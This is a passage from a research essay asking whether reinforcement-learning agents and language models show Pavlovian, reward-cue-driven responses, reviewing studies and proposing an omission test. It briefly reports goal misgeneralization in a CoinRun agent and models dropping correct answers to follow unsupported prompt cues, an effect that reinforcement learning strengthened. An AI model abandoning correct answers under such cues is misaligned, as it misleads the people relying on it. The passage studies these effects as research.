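*CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Changes to training can prevent this behaviour. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. One would expect this of faulty generalisation, since the agent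 stops making the mistake once its training levels include coins in more varied places.

### Predicted reward inside language models

A language model would need some internal prediction of reward to show a Pavlovian response, and there is now evidence that language models have one. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks. The model learned them from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The researchers split its internal activity into simpler features and found some that closely matched temporal-difference errors. Altering these features changed the model's estimates of action values. The model had developed them only from learning to predict the next piece of text.

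Xu and colleagues looked for similar signals in models solving mathematics problems. The activity of a small set of units, which they call "value neurons", predicts whether the model will reach the right answer, even before it starts writing. Other units, which they call "dopamine neurons", tend to become more active when a reasoning step makes success more likely and less active when the model makes an error.

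In one model, the researchers switched off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, while switching off as many random units barely changed it. Accuracy on factual questions, which they tested for only one of these layers, stayed about the same. They treat this as preliminary evidence, partly because some of the chosen units may just have unusually large activity, and switching those off could disrupt reasoning even if they had nothing to do with reward.

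The predicted reward in this experiment was the model's chance of answering correctly. The model had no cue to approach, and switching off the neurons made it reason badly instead of weakening a particular response. The neurons could supply the value that a Pavlovian response needs, but the experiment does not show that they trigger one.

### Approach and avoidance in language models

One study, *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports Pavlovian biases in language models. The researchers gave a gambling task to four older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. On each of 90 trials, the model chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Each model did the task 30 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 747 people.

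They fitted a formula with separate biases for gambles that could win points and gambles that could lose them. When a bias b is positive, the formula is:

p(gamble) = b + (1 − b) × σ(μ × difference in value)

GPT-4.1 had a positive bias towards gambles for gains, about as strong as in people. GPT-4 and GPT-4o tended to avoid such gambles.

The bias is Pavlovian in the sense that it does not depend on which option is better. But it also doesn't vary with predicted reward, because b is the same for every gamble for gains. With b = 0.2, the model would take at least a fifth of these gambles, whether they offered 10 points or 100. The formula therefore describes something closer to a fixed action preference that differs between gains and losses. The study also doesn't show whether the bias would persist if gambling cancelled the reward.

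The Iowa Gambling Task has more of a conflict, because players draw cards from four decks and the two with larger wins lose money overall. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that language models switched to the better decks faster than people did over 80 rounds. We would expect slow switching if large wins attracted the models regardless of the consequences, so this is some evidence against a lasting attraction. However, drawing from a bad deck still brings some wins, whereas a peck on the omission schedule is never rewarded.

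In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), researchers changed how much a model gambled by shifting its internal activity along a direction associated with heavier betting on a slot machine. The same direction affected risky investment choices in the model Gemma, but carried over only partly to a third game and to another model, LLaMA. This shows that a model can have a fairly general tendency to bet. To show that the tendency is Pavlovian, the researchers would have to find that predicted reward itself shifts the model's activity along this direction.

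*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models work better when success brings an outcome they value. Seven models were given the same writing or translation task twice, with prompts that differed only in what would happen if the model succeeded, such as how many lives it would save. Judges who did not know the promised outcomes then compared the two texts. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. This counts somewhat against the idea that predicted reward invigorates whatever a model does, as a cue for food invigorates a rat's lever pressing. But the quality of a text is a poor measure of readiness to act, and the outcome depended on success, so this was not a test of transfer.

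The most persistent cue-driven behaviour in language models has no clear connection with reward. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines why models give up a correct answer when a cue in the prompt points to another one without giving real evidence for it. Resetting eight attention heads, which are small components of a model, undid most of these changes in three of five models. Most of the models already followed such cues before they were trained to act as assistants.

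Later training can strengthen the effect. The researchers compared models that had learned from pairs of better and worse answers with the final versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The cue's effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. This does not necessarily contradict the argument that training on reward removes responses that reduce reward. Following the cue may not have reduced reward in training, and may even have increased it, since the models that score answers can learn to give higher scores to answers that follow the cue. The cue also predicts an answer rather than a reward, so the models could be using it as a hint.

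None of these experiments used the four conditions of the human go/no-go task. A text version would be easy to build and would show whether a model is worse at withholding a response when doing so wins a reward than when it avoids a loss. An omission schedule would be needed to test whether that difference lasts when it makes the model lose every reward.

### An omission test for agents

Such a test could begin with an agent that has trained on many tasks in which approaching signs of reward usually leads to reward. The experimenter shows it new cues and follows each one with a reward of a different size, whatever the agent does. An agent with a Pavlovian response should approach the cues, and do so more often or more quickly when they predict larger rewards.

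The experimenter then introduces a red cue and a white cue. The agent loses the reward if it touches the red cue, but it can touch the white cue without losing anything. As in Schwartz and Williams's experiment with pigeons, the white cue is a yoked control, so it brings reward as often as the red one. If the agent touches the two cues equally often, it is ignoring the consequences. If it touches the red cue less but still loses many rewards, it is behaving like the pigeons, with both Pavlovian and instrumental control influencing its behaviour.

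The experimenter should run this test on two copies of the agent, one that keeps learning and one with frozen weights. Testing the frozen copy shows the effects of earlier training, but it doesn't distinguish a Pavlovian response from an outdated habit, because that copy cannot unlearn either. Even a frozen agent may adapt if it has a memory, as a language model does when its prompt includes earlier trials. Erasing this record between trials for some copies would show how much they rely on it.

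The explanations make different predictions for the parts of the test:

| Explanation | New cue paired with reward | Cue predicts a larger reward | Omission with learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian response | Agent approaches it | Stronger approach | Approach persists |
| Outdated habit | Little approach | Little change | Approach fades |
| Fixed action preference | Approach only if the usual movement leads there | No change | Approach fades, unless a penalty or limit preserves it |
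| Faulty generalisation | Approach if it resembles an old target | Change only if the resemblance changes | Approach fades once the agent can tell the cues apart |

Two precautions would make the results easier to interpret. Many agents take some actions at random to explore, so the experimenter should compare touches of the red cue with touches of a cue that predicts nothing. An agent that almost never holds back may also keep touching the red cue only because it has not discovered that holding back is rewarded. Blocking its way to the cue on some trials would let it collect that reward and learn from it.

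If training includes a penalty for leaving an earlier policy, the experimenter should repeat the test without the penalty. If the response then disappears, the penalty was maintaining it. The response could still be Pavlovian, so the experimenter should also vary the size of the reward while the penalty is in place.

For a language model, the test could be a text game in which points follow a particular word unless the model selects that word. The instructions should not reveal the rule, because the model could then avoid the word by reasoning instead of learning from the outcomes. Using several unfamiliar versions of the game would make the model less likely to recognise the experiment from its training data.

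Researchers can also test this more directly in an artificial agent once they have found where it represents predicted reward, by raising or lowering that value for the red cue without changing the agent's record of past outcomes. If the value triggers the approach, the agent should touch the cue more when they raise the value and less when they lower it, even though touching still cancels the reward.
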